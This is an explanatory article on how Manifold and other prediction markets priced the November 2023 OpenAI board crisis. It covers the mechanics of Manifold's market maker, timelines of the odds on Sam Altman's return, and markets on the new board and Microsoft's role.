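# Manifold's prediction markets on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

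## What was Manifold's OpenAI dashboard, and how did its markets work?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported the company's claim that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder, quit the same day, according to Fortune (2023). During the next four days of bargaining, Microsoft said it was hiring Altman, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign. On the night of 21–22 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board.

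Throughout those days, people bet on the outcome at Manifold, a prediction market site that Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded in December 2021. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens, so a share's price can be read as the event's probability. If a share that pays 1 sells for 0.50, anyone who thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening expects to gain 0.10 per share and has a reason to keep buying until the price rises. Manifold also had pages called dashboards, which showed several markets on one story alongside links to news. One dashboard covered the turmoil at OpenAI.

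### Play money, and creators who judge their own questions

Anyone could open a market about anything on Manifold, whereas staff chose the questions on most older prediction sites. Whoever opened a market also decided how it resolved. James Grugett's launch announcement gave the example of a market on whether a date will go well, which the person who went on the date then judges. Grugett acknowledged that bettors would have no recourse if a creator was dishonest or if they disagreed with the ruling.

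All the bets were in mana (Ṁ), the site's play money. In *Manifold Markets* (2024), the trader Bayesian Investor called this the most important fact about Manifold and described mana as "for most purposes not real money". But users could buy mana, at 100 to the dollar according to an early guide on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, and could turn it into charitable donations at the same rate. In a December update to its investors, Manifold (2023) reported selling only $142,000 of mana that year, to a little over 1,700 customers.

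Grugett argued that play-money prices are worth taking seriously because traders are accountable for their bets. Mana is scarce, so people who bet well have more to bet next time, while people who bet badly lose influence. A Twitter poll gives every voter the same weight, whatever their record. The argument depends on having enough traders who play to win, and not every market had them. Manifold warned in an early FAQ that many markets had few participants, sometimes fewer than five, and that nothing prevented a creator from manipulating a market for profit.

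The creator's discretion mattered more for some questions than others. *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI at the end of 2024?* left little room for it, because the market would resolve YES if Altman held the job at the end of the year, even if he had left and come back in between. Another market asked *Will, in a year, the new OpenAI board appear to be politically independent* of Altman, the company and Microsoft. Its creator called the question "incredibly fuzzy and subjective" and promised to resolve it by personal judgement, or by that of a council of moderators if anyone disputed the result. Manifold has since taken over managing that market. According to its current FAQ, Manifold still leaves resolution to creators, but its moderators overturn rulings in exceptional cases.

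A creator could also resolve a market to a percentage. If a market resolves at 30%, a holder of 100 YES shares receives Ṁ30 and a holder of 100 NO shares receives Ṁ70.

### What a bet does to the price

Manifold used an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and adjusts it with each bet, drawing on a pool of YES and NO shares. This let people bet without waiting for someone to take the other side, as a buyer on a stock exchange needs a seller. Manifold had tens of thousands of markets, and many had too few traders to match bets reliably.

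Take the simplest case, a pool of 1,000 YES shares and 1,000 NO shares. The price of YES is the NO shares divided by all the shares:

price = NO / (YES + NO) = 1,000 / 2,000 = 50%

Someone now bets Ṁ100 on YES. A YES share and a NO share are together always worth Ṁ1, because exactly one of them will pay Ṁ1. The system can therefore turn the Ṁ100 into 100 new pairs, which brings the pool to 1,100 of each share. The market maker then gives the bettor YES shares until the product of the two share counts in the pool is back to 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000. With 1,100 NO shares in the pool, that leaves 1,000,000 / 1,100, or about 909 YES shares. The bettor gets the other 191, and the new price is 1,100 / (909 + 1,100), or about 54.8%.

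The bettor has paid an average of Ṁ0.52 a share, between the old price and the new one. If the answer is YES, the 191 shares pay Ṁ191, regardless of later bets.

This matches Manifold's own documentation, which adds weights to the formula. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, which describes the system as it stood in 2022, each Ṁ1 bet creates one YES and one NO share, and the formula keeps a weighted geometric mean of the two piles constant. The weights come from the opening probability that the creator picks. At 50% they are equal, and keeping √(YES × NO) constant is the same as keeping the product constant. For a market that opens at probability p, the constant is YES^p × NO^(1−p), and the price is p·NO / (p·NO + (1−p)·YES). This lets a creator open a market at 20%, say, with equal piles of shares.

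The unweighted version is also Manifold's. The company called its market maker Maniswap, and the code of *prediction_market*, a software library that implements it, includes a worked example copied from Manifold's description. In the example, a pool of 3 YES and 2 NO shares has a product of 6 and a price of 40%. When a trader spends 1 on YES, the pool grows to 4 YES and 3 NO, and 2 YES shares must then be removed to restore the product to 6. That leaves 2 YES and 3 NO, a price of 60%.

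The constant product follows from requiring that the price always equal NO / (YES + NO). If the piles hold y YES shares and n NO shares, a trader who spends a tiny sum dm on YES adds dm to both piles and takes out dm divided by the price, or dm(y + n)/n, in YES shares. The NO pile therefore grows by dm, and the YES pile changes by dm − dm(y + n)/n = −(y/n)dm. So n·dy + y·dn = 0, and the product y·n stays the same. *Designing Prediction Markets* gives a derivation of this kind.

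Fees and limit orders made real trades differ from the simple formula. Under Manifold's 2022 fee schedule, the fee on the Ṁ100 bet above would have been about Ṁ4.50. Limit orders were standing offers to bet at a chosen price, and the site filled trades against them before using the pool. A large limit order can therefore keep the price from moving while a lot of mana is traded.

The size of the pool decides how far a bet moves the price. Here is the same Ṁ100 bet on YES in four markets that all start at 50%, leaving out fees and limit orders:

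| Shares of each kind in the pool | YES shares for Ṁ100 | Average price per share | Price after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | Ṁ0.75 | 90% |
| 100 | 150 | Ṁ0.67 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 191 | Ṁ0.52 | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | 199 | Ṁ0.50 | 50.5% |

The top row shows an ordinary case. By default, a creator put Ṁ50 into a new market's pool, according to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* (the 2022 guide gives Ṁ100). So in a market only minutes old, one person could move the price from even odds to 90% with about a dollar's worth of mana. The next person could push it back almost as easily, and would profit from doing so if the first had been wrong. Pools grew as more people traded, but a sudden jump in a young market may have come from one excited user.

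A large trading volume also doesn't prove that a market was hard to move. A Manifold help page explained that past trades have paired YES buyers with NO buyers, and their shares are now locked in. A new bet needs someone willing to take the other side at that moment. The biggest of the OpenAI markets was on why the board had fired Altman. *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), a survey by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, put its volume at Ṁ1.7 million, or about $17,000 at 100 mana to the dollar. That is a lot of betting for a play-money site, but it is a total of past trades and doesn't measure the pool.

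The people who fund a market's pool lose mana when a bettor correctly moves the price in response to news. Pushing the 1,000-share market from 50% to 90% takes Ṁ2,000 and leaves 333 YES shares in the pool. If the answer is then YES, the pool's value falls from Ṁ1,000 to Ṁ333, and the bettor makes the Ṁ667 difference as profit. A market's backers were therefore in effect paying people to bring news to it quickly. Manifold (2022) proposed letting backers confine their contribution to a range of prices, which would protect them from news that sent the probability to 0 or 1, but this was a draft design that had not been built as of December 2022.

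Many of the OpenAI markets had a list of answers instead of yes or no. In some, the probabilities had to add up to 100%, and in others, each answer was a separate question. In an older version of these multiple-answer markets, a winner's payout could shrink if other people later bought the same answer. Manifold introduced fixed payouts for multiple-answer markets in the summer of 2023.

### The page that survives

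The dashboard was titled "Sama Drama", after Altman's Twitter handle. Manifold's page survives in a copy from September 2025. A market on who runs OpenAI is at the top, with Altman at 99.0% and Murati, Brockman and "No One, or Unknown" at 0.1% each. Links beside it lead to three stories from May 2024: Scarlett Johansson's legal threat over a ChatGPT voice, the leaked documents on OpenAI's treatment of former employees, and the departure of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had helped to remove Altman. A second market follows, with four answers about an unannounced project, possibly Sutskever's next one. The copy preserves both markets' answers and prices but not their titles.

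Manifold's general AI page, as it stood in July 2025, includes an older copy. "Sama Drama" was then one of nine dashboards on AI. Another of the nine, titled "OpenAI", covered the company's products, including its video generator Sora, and had nothing about the board.

The prices under "Sama Drama" are identical in the two copies. One of them is a 1.7% chance that the unannounced project would show results in 2024, a year that had been over for months. These markets had probably closed without being resolved. Whatever the reason, the 99.0% for Altman does not show what bettors believed in November 2023, and even as a later price it has no firm date.

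No copy or description of the dashboard from November 2023 appears to survive, so the markets, prices and headlines it showed during the crisis are unknown. The dashboard may not have existed during those five days, since someone could have made it for the events of May 2024.

The feature's history narrows this down only a little. Manifold (2022) first built "Dashboards" in August 2022 and renamed them "Posts" in the same code change. A year later it was preparing dashboards again. On 19 December 2023 Bransfield (2023), a Manifold user, proposed using "the dashboard function" for lists of three to six markets with a short introduction, so dashboards were in use by then. The feature may well have been ready in time for Altman's firing, but no dashboard appears in Alexander's 4 December survey of the OpenAI markets.

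Individual markets had their own links to the news. The market on whether Altman would be chief executive at the end of 2024 listed seven events, from the announcement of the "leadership transition" to his return. Any reconstruction of the prices has to start from individual markets like that one.

### Why Manifold wanted such pages

One reason was clutter. Bransfield counted 37,011 markets on the site that December and complained that this made it hard to find anything interesting. (Manifold reported 73,000 new markets in 2023, so Bransfield's count probably covers only the open ones.) During a fast-moving story, users opened dozens of overlapping markets, and newcomers needed a place to start.

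The other reason was LK-99, a material that a group of South Korean researchers had made and, in July 2023, announced was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Laboratories around the world rushed to check the claim. Manifold's market, *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?*, eventually drew 6,622 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Markets*. In its August update to investors, Manifold called the episode its largest growth event so far, with 5.6 million views and 277,000 unique visitors in thirty days. Those visitors were about a sixth of the number it reported for all of 2023, if the two counts measure the same thing.

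The company took this as proof of its strategy. Because users wrote the questions, good markets on superconductors existed before the story broke. Play money let visitors from Twitter start betting at once, and it meant Manifold didn't have to wait for regulators, as a real-money exchange such as Kalshi would have. The price swings then became news themselves and brought in more people. Manifold wondered why earlier markets had not spread in the same way. It guessed that this was partly because it had since built up a following on Twitter, and partly because LK-99 was a rare case of an important question with no trusted authority to settle it. The same update listed "dashboards" among upcoming features.

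The OpenAI crisis fit the pattern fairly well because the board gave almost no reasons, very few people knew what had happened, and at least one market in Alexander's survey had been running since September. By then Manifold was also better at directing people to the markets they wanted. In its October update, Manifold reported that it now showed new users markets on topics they had picked, and that the share of them who placed a bet had risen from about 40% to about 70%.

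In the December update, Manifold told investors that it had made news "a first-class feature of the site". It also said it had established itself as "a credible epistemic institution" on subjects including the "OpenAI board drama", the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and the war between Israel and Hamas. Manifold was praising itself to its funders, and the support it offered was favourable coverage in the New York Times and from well-known writers. That coverage is evidence of attention, but little evidence of how accurate the prices were.

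## How did the odds of Altman's return move with the news?

The odds of Altman's return collapsed when the board fired him, recovered over the weekend as reporters described talks to bring him back, fell again on Sunday night, and climbed from Monday until the deal. Scott Alexander described a Manifold chart with this shape in the December survey on Astral Codex Ten. The chart embedded in the survey wrongly showed a gradual decline from October to late November, as if traders had expected the firing. On Manifold's own site, the price held steady until it collapsed on the day of the firing. Alexander blamed a bug in the embedding.

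The shape is much harder to quantify. The obvious source is *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI at the end of 2024?*, which had 633 traders and Ṁ520,000 in bets by September 2024. (It may be the market in Alexander's chart, but Alexander's commentary doesn't name the question.) Manifold marked seven events on the market's page: the firing, The Verge's report of talks on reinstating Altman, Altman's visit to the office, the appointment of Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, Microsoft's hiring of Altman, the employees' letter, and the return. No published account appears to give the price at any of the seven. Most of the dated prices come from two real-money sites, Kalshi and Polymarket (which takes bets in cryptocurrency). The rest come from passing remarks by people who were watching Manifold.

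### Four different questions

These sites were not asking the same thing. Polymarket's contract paid out if Altman resumed his role by the end of 2023, according to the wording on Struct's *Sam back as CEO of OpenAI*, a page that tracks trades in it. Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) allowed a year longer but required OpenAI to announce Altman as its next permanent chief executive, so an interim appointment would not count. Metaculus, where people submit probabilities and don't bet, set the latest deadline in *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?*

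| Site | What had to happen | Deadline | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Altman resumes his role as chief executive | 31 December 2023 | $367,000 traded, 225 traders |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces Altman as its next permanent chief executive | 31 December 2024 | $72,692 traded, all candidates together |
| Metaculus | Altman returns as chief executive | End of 2025 | 179 forecasters |
| Manifold | Altman is chief executive on the last day of 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 633 traders, Ṁ520,000 (September 2024) |

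Metaculus's question had a later deadline than Polymarket's, which gave Altman more time to return, so the same beliefs would produce a higher probability on Metaculus. Manifold's question required Altman to return and then keep the job for 13 months. Suppose traders gave him a 60% chance of returning and, if he did, an 85% chance of still being there at the end of 2024. The right probability on Manifold would be 0.60 × 0.85, or 51%. A market on the return alone would be nine points higher, even if its traders held the same beliefs.

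### Friday to Sunday: down, up, down

On Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing, Manifold's markets still suggested that Altman's departure was permanent. A newsletter writer who reviewed them that day summarized the odds of his return within a year as "Probably not". Murati led the market on the next permanent chief executive, and the most likely outcome for Altman was founding another company. The newsletter gave no percentages. Press coverage that morning also suggested a permanent departure. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) cites a New York Times report that Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new AI company to investors.

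That changed in the afternoon, when The Verge reported at 5:44 pm (all times are US Eastern) that the board was discussing Altman's return. Six minutes later, Forbes published a story on investors' plans to force the board to act, and the Wall Street Journal published its own report at 6:28 pm. These times come from *Altman firing retaliation incoming?* (trevor, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong that collected the three reports. The Information, a technology news site, added that the directors would have to leave if Altman came back.

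At 10:19 pm (apparently UTC), a commenter on the EA Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (Larks, 2023) wrote that Manifold was at 50% on Altman returning as chief executive and at 38% on his starting another AI company. The 50% is the only Manifold figure on his return from those days with a known time of day. The commenter didn't say which market it came from, and there were several. When a reader of the LessWrong post asked whether a prediction market on reinstatement existed, someone replied, "There's a bunch." The 50% could refer to a deadline weeks or a year away.

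By Sunday, Altman's return looked close. Oreskovic recounted that OpenAI's chief strategy officer had told staff on Saturday night that the company was "optimistic" about it. Altman and Brockman were now at headquarters, meeting executives who wanted the board to resign. At 4:03 pm, Altman posted a photo of himself wearing a visitor's pass. Some people in the LessWrong thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* had suspected that the reports of talks came only from Altman's supporters. After the photo, one commenter conceded that OpenAI had at least invited him in.

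Late that evening Bloomberg reported that Murati was working to rehire Altman and Brockman. Minutes later The Information reported that Sutskever had told staff Altman would not return and Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, would take over as interim chief executive. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023), published at 11:55 pm, included both reports.

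CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) reported that Polymarket's odds of Altman returning by the end of the year had fallen to 10%, and that the outcome had "flipped" during Sunday on the news about Shear. That suggests a price above 50% earlier in the day, but CoinDesk gave no figure. The reaction on Manifold seems to have been milder. A LessWrong user who posted the news that night wrote that Manifold was "not totally convinced", and guessed that the reason was the difference between an interim chief executive and a permanent one. If so, Manifold's traders may have been just as pessimistic about Altman as Polymarket's, but answering a different question.

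### Monday to Wednesday: the climb

At around 3 am Eastern on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman. Polymarket's 10% price probably came slightly earlier. CoinDesk reported it in a story published at 7:44 am with no time zone, which would be 2:44 am Eastern if the time is in UTC. The story doesn't mention Microsoft's announcement, which would be a strange omission if it had been published at 7:44 am Eastern, almost five hours after the announcement. So Shear's appointment alone was probably enough to bring the price down to 10%.

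The end-of-2024 market on Manifold may have fallen about as far. One entry in its comments records a purchase of Ṁ20 of YES, about 20 cents, that moved the price from 11% to 12%. The entry is undated, but the comments are sorted by date and it sits between the first rumours of a return and the return itself, which would fit Sunday night or Monday.

In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, published in Fortune on Monday morning, Shontell (2023) wrote that the affair was unresolved, even though it "seemed to wrap" with Nadella's announcement. More than 500 of about 700 employees had by then signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman, had signed it too. Investors could lose their stakes, and employees could lose a planned share sale at an $86 billion valuation. Shontell thought Adam D'Angelo might be the next director to change sides, and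 that a majority for reversing the decision would give Altman a path back.

Fortune published that at 11:39 am. Around the middle of the same day, Polymarket's price was as low as 18 cents, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar*. Shontell gave no probability, and "far from over" is compatible with a one-in-five chance, so Altman's return doesn't show that the journalist was right and the market wrong. Both the article and the price implied that a return was possible but had not been arranged.

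The price then rose to 50 cents and stayed between 48 and 53 through the afternoon. Late in the evening, Bloomberg reported intensive negotiations to reunite the company, and the price "flipped again", in CoinDesk's words, to 55. Because the price had been around 50 all afternoon, this flip was a move of only a few cents across the halfway mark. CoinDesk published the story at 7:33 am on Tuesday, again with no time zone. If that time is UTC, it was 2:33 am Eastern.

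A smaller Polymarket contract on whether Shear would be chief executive at the end of the week stood at 68 cents. That price and the 55 cents on Altman add up to 123 cents, which implies at least a 23% chance that Shear would last the week and Altman would return later in the year. Traders therefore seem to have expected a longer fight than occurred, although few people were betting on Shear, so that price may not have meant much.

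Kalshi opened its market only at 4:45 pm on Monday, three days after the firing and several hours after the employees' letter. The price of Altman stayed near 60 cents through the evening. Gutierrez and O'Malley, in *Betting on Sam Altman*, a newsletter on investing, recorded 59% on Tuesday morning and 78% late that afternoon. The contract peaked at 88 cents on Tuesday and was back down to 76 before OpenAI announced the deal, according to Kalshi's *But can they predict which board members will survive the coming purge?*

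That article claimed that for Kalshi's traders the return was "already a foregone conclusion" and that they had been bullish "from the start". But they started trading on Monday evening, after the worst of the bad news for Altman. A price of 76 cents also implies a 24% chance that he would not return, and the price fell in its last move before the announcement.

OpenAI announced the agreement at 1:03 am on Wednesday 22 November, judging by the ID of its Twitter post. About two and a half hours later, CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* listed the winners and losers on Polymarket. One trader had bought at an average of 65 cents and was up 50%, and another had bought at 46 cents and was up 114%. Both gains correspond to a price of about 98 cents. The first trader had put in roughly $30,000, more than a tenth of the money CoinDesk counted on the contract.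 Another user, trading under the name Ilya Sutskever, had bet on NO and lost about $10,000.

The agreement was only in principle. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) dates the formal reinstatement to 29 November. Metaculus's forecast was at 99% when its question resolved YES, but its forecasts during the crisis are missing.

On Manifold, one trader asked why the end-of-2024 market was not above 95% now that Altman was back. Another answered, "He could rejoin but leave within a year". The price was 93% in September 2024 and 96% in late November, when the market was listed beside Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company*. The published copies predate the creator's final ruling, which should have been YES because Altman stayed through the end of the year. Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman leave OpenAI (again) before 2025?* (2024)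 resolved NO.

### Did prices move before the press?

These are the reports and prices with at least an approximate time, assuming the two CoinDesk stories and the forum comments use UTC.

| Eastern time | News | Price on Altman's return |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 18 Nov, 5:44 pm | The Verge: board discussing his return | |
| Sat, 10:19 pm | | Manifold 50% (question unknown) |
| Sun 19 Nov, by 11:55 pm | The Information: Shear takes over | |
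| Mon 20 Nov, 2:44 am | | Polymarket 10% |
| Mon, about 3 am | Nadella: Microsoft has hired Altman | |
| Mon, by 9:31 am | Employees' letter, about 500 signatures | |
| Mon, around midday | | Polymarket 18% |
| Mon, afternoon | | Polymarket 48–53% |
| Mon, late evening | Bloomberg: intensive negotiations | Kalshi about 60% |
| Tue 21 Nov, 2:33 am | | Polymarket 55% |
| Tue, morning | | Kalshi 59% |
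| Tue, late afternoon | | Kalshi 78% |
| Wed 22 Nov, 1:03 am | OpenAI announces his return | |
| Wed, 3:26 am | | Polymarket about 98% |

The odds mostly followed the news. A commenter quoted Manifold's odds at 50% four and a half hours after The Verge's report, and mentioned the press reports in the same comment. Polymarket fell to 10% after reporters broke the news about Shear (CoinDesk credited Bloomberg, and Robison credited The Information). Polymarket was still at about 18% when the employees' letter had been public for at least a couple of hours. Either traders were slow to see what the letter meant, or they thought the board wouldn't give in. The second view had some basis, since the board had just ignored a weekend of pressure from investors and executives.

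Polymarket's rise from 18% to about 50% on Monday afternoon is the best candidate for a price that moved before the news, since it came hours before Bloomberg reported negotiations. Traders could have bought on public information alone. Sutskever had publicly changed his mind, the number of signatures was growing, and Shontell had explained in Fortune how the board might flip. Prediction markets reward traders who put such facts together sooner than others. Kalshi's rise on Tuesday is harder to place because no report with a known time matches it, but by then it was public knowledge that the two sides were talking.

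Some Manifold traders suspected that insiders were betting. In the end-of-2024 market, one person asked why the price was so high and whether there was news of a return. Another joked that a few mana on NO was a cheap way "to find out who the OpenAI insiders are". If these comments came before The Verge's report, they might point to inside knowledge, but they have no timestamps, and someone who read the report ten minutes before the rest of the thread could have made the same trades. Nobody in the thread offered evidence of insider trading. Kalshi's rules barred OpenAI's employees, and anyone else holding material non-public information, from trading its contract.

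The prices used here are hours apart, so they would not reveal whether the market moved five minutes before The Verge published a story. Detecting that would require matching individual trades to the minute each story appeared.

### Scoring the forecasts

One common way to grade a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Altman returned, so three of the prices above score as follows:

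- Polymarket's 10% early on Monday: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81
- Polymarket's 55% early on Tuesday: (0.55 − 1)² ≈ 0.20
- Kalshi's 78% late on Tuesday afternoon: (0.78 − 1)² ≈ 0.05

This doesn't make Kalshi the better forecaster, because its traders had more than half a day of extra news and its market gave the event an extra year to happen. Kalshi's 59% on Tuesday morning scores 0.17, close to Polymarket's score a few hours earlier. Kalshi's market also opened too late to be scored on the hours after Shear's appointment, when Polymarket's score was worst.

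The 0.81 also doesn't show that 10% was a bad forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Someone whose 10% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will score 0.81 on one in ten of them and 0.01 on the rest, for an average of 0.09. Altman's return could be the one in ten, or the traders could have badly underestimated his chances, and a single result isn't enough to tell which.

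It takes many events to tell whether a forecast was too low or an unlikely event simply happened. If 100 independent events each have a 10% chance, about 10 should happen, give or take 3. If 30 happened, forecasts of 10% were clearly too low. The many prices from those five days can't replace the 100 events because they all forecast a single outcome, whether Altman would return as OpenAI's CEO.

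## How did the markets on the board and on Microsoft turn out?

Three of the four directors who had fired Altman lost their seats when he returned. They were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Sutskever, even though he had changed sides. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed. On the day of the deal, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported that two outsiders were joining D'Angelo: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

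### How wording decided the bets on departures

Three sites had asked whether the directors would leave, and their questions resolved differently on the same event. Metaculus' *Will the majority of OpenAI's Board of Directors leave the Board* (2023) set a deadline of 1 December and resolved YES, with its 59 forecasters' final prediction at 93%. Three of the four directors left, so the question would have resolved NO if one more had stayed.

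Polymarket's contract paid YES only if all four directors resigned or lost their positions by the end of 26 November, according to the rules that Struct (2023) lists. D'Angelo stayed, so under those rules the contract could only resolve NO, though the page doesn't record the payout on the $45,000 traded. The rules also defined resignation as "officially stepping down", which Toner did only on 29 November, in a statement that the blogger Zvi reprinted in full in *OpenAI: Altman Returns*. So YES might have lost even under a deal that removed all four directors, because the formalities took a week.

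Kalshi's *OpenAI board members leaving before 2024?* (2023) had a separate contract for each director, and an announced departure counted even if it took effect later. The contract on Toner closed at 10:22 am on 22 November, about nine hours after OpenAI announced the deal and a week before Toner formally resigned. The contracts on Toner, McCauley and Sutskever resolved YES, and the one on D'Angelo resolved NO.

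Someone who foresaw exactly this outcome on Monday night should have forecast YES on Metaculus, bet NO on Polymarket and bet both ways on Kalshi, so quoting any one of them as "the odds that the board goes" would be misleading. None of the three appears to have a published price from before the deal, so it isn't possible to tell whose traders predicted the outcome.

Polymarket had another contract on whether Sutskever would still work full-time at OpenAI through 1 January 2024, which was a separate question from whether he would leave the board. YES cost 99.9 cents in the last trades that Struct shows. He left the company in May 2024.

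Polymarket also had a contract on whether OpenAI or Altman would announce by 30 November that he was rejoining the board, where he had held a seat until he was fired. He didn't rejoin until March 2024. In the trades that Struct lists, the price of YES fell from about 2 cents to 0.1 cents, but one buyer paid 23 cents a share for 75 shares when the price just before and after was 0.1 cents. Reading that trade as the market's probability would give 23% instead of 0.1%.

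### Guessing the next board

The deal left OpenAI with three directors, whose job was to choose more. In his first statement as chairman, Taylor promised a "qualified, diverse Board" with experience in areas from technology to safety to policy, but he didn't name any new directors or say how many there would be.

Manifold's traders had already started guessing. Manifold's *Who will be on OpenAI's board of directors* asked about the membership one year after the firing, on the morning of 18 November 2024. It was an independent-answers market: each name was its own yes-or-no question, and every correct name paid out. By September 2024 it had 117 traders and Ṁ59,000 in bets. These were its prices then:

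| Group | Prices in September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Sitting directors | Summers 94%, D'Angelo 92%, Altman 92%, Taylor 91% |
| Directors who left in November 2023 | Brockman 6%, Sutskever 5%, Toner 2%, McCauley 2% |
| Microsoft executives | Kevin Scott 6%, Satya Nadella 4%, Eric Horvitz 4% |
| Others | Brian Chesky 6%, Diane Greene 5%, Penny Pritzker 5%, Geoffrey Hinton 4%, Fei-Fei Li 4%, Paul Graham 4%, Will Hurd 3%, Emmett Shear 1.9% |
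| No board at all | 4% |

Taylor may have had the lowest price of the four sitting directors because he had said he would step away once the transition was done. A trader quoted that remark in the comments.

The long shots look overpriced with two months left to run. Brockman was at 6% although he was on leave from the company for the rest of the year. A NO share in a 4% answer costs Ṁ0.96 and pays Ṁ1, so correcting the price means locking up mana for two months to earn about 4%. Few people bother, so prices near 0% or 100% in small markets are rough estimates.

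On 8 March 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced Altman's return to the board and three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. None of the three is among the market's answers. One trader, "playing Devil's advocate", called the market "particularly bad" at predicting them, and wondered whether more of the 73 people who had traded by then should have suggested names. The same trader added that a company's choice of directors may depend so much on personal relationships that outsiders can't forecast it. Someone replied that the main problem was that "the option space is practically endless".

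The reply is mostly right. Suppose 1,000 people were plausible candidates and OpenAI was going to pick three. With nothing to tell the candidates apart, the right price for each would be 0.3%, and traders would gain little by entering a thousand names at that price. They instead entered people who were already under discussion. Zvi's November post, for example, had floated Paul Graham (a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator) and Emmett Shear, and both are in the table. Following the company closely didn't help much either. Zvi had written at length about the crisis, but admitted in March that none of the three new directors had ever come up on the blog.

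Still, the format made the problem worse. In a market where the answers' probabilities must sum to one, an "Other" answer can cover names nobody has thought of. This market had no such answer, so it didn't show how likely traders thought a surprise was.

By November 2024 the board had nine members, after Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, joined. The market's 20 answers covered four of the nine, though the September copy may have cut off names that traders added late. Those 20 prices have an average Brier score of about 0.003 against the actual membership, which is close to perfect. The five missing directors don't affect the score because the market had no prices for them.

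By the market's rules, the answers for Summers, D'Angelo, Altman and Taylor should have resolved YES. The copy that Manifold served in 2025 shows neither prices nor payouts, so the final resolution is missing.

An earlier version of the question asked who would be on the board on 1 January 2024. In the December survey on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported that most traders did not expect a new board by then, and they were right. The few who did favoured Silicon Valley businesspeople and hardly anyone known for concern about AI safety. Alexander had suggested that D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers would each pick two allies, which might have put several safety advocates on the board, but he thought the traders were leaning against this theory. The traders were roughly right about the type of director. The three named in March were all experienced executives, and Zvi could find no record of any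 of them expressing a view on AI risk. The January version's prices and resolution are also missing.

Board membership was a matter of public record, but the market on whether the new board would look politically independent after a year required a judgement about power. Its creator leaned towards NO if Altman packed the board with allies, and towards YES if it filled up with people worried about AI safety, or with a mixture. The board that emerged fits neither description. Zvi thought the new directors lacked strong known ties to Altman, but also expected them to let him do as he liked in normal times. The creator could have defended either ruling, and Manifold's copy of the page doesn't show how the market resolved.

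### Microsoft as employer, director or observer

Microsoft had put more than $10 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on its board. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023), published during the weekend of the crisis, noted that some people faulted Nadella for this. Microsoft could end up as Altman's employer, with a voting seat on the board, or as a non-voting observer at board meetings. A market on "Microsoft's role" could have meant any of these.

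On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. The employees' letter said Microsoft had promised positions to everyone at OpenAI. But Fortune (2023) cited a report in The Verge that the hire was not final, and that Altman and Brockman would still return to OpenAI if the directors who had removed Altman resigned. They returned two days after Nadella's announcement.

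No price survives from any Manifold market on whether Altman or OpenAI's staff would take the Microsoft jobs. The closest is a copy of Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* (2023), which also covered joining a competitor before 2025. Metaculus opened the question on 18 November, two days before Nadella's announcement. The criteria were broader than the title, which fits Microsoft poorly because it was OpenAI's largest backer. Both men had to be co-founders or employees of the same company, other than OpenAI, that aimed to train foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT). Microsoft would probably have qualified, but only once the two were employees. Under a rule like Kalshi's for the directors, where an announcement was enough, Nadella's post could have settled the question on Monday morning, two days before the plan fell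 through.

The Metaculus question, which had 130 forecasters, resolved NO. Manifold's copy had 42 traders and stood at 3% in late November 2024. That was a year after Microsoft's offer, so the figure doesn't show what traders thought of the offer when it was made.

Kalshi's rules for a contract on whether Altman would announce a new AI organisation avoided the ambiguity by excluding his Microsoft role "announced on November 20, 2023". Another Manifold market, on what Altman would do by June 2024, had 71 traders and did resolve, but Accrue's *Markets by Jacob* lists it without its answers or prices.

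RyanBeck (2023), in *Will OpenAI have fewer than the following numbers of employees*, asked Metaculus's forecasters whether OpenAI would shrink below 600, 300 or 100 people before 2024. All three questions resolved NO, which rules out a mass move to Microsoft that year, but a few dozen people could still have left.

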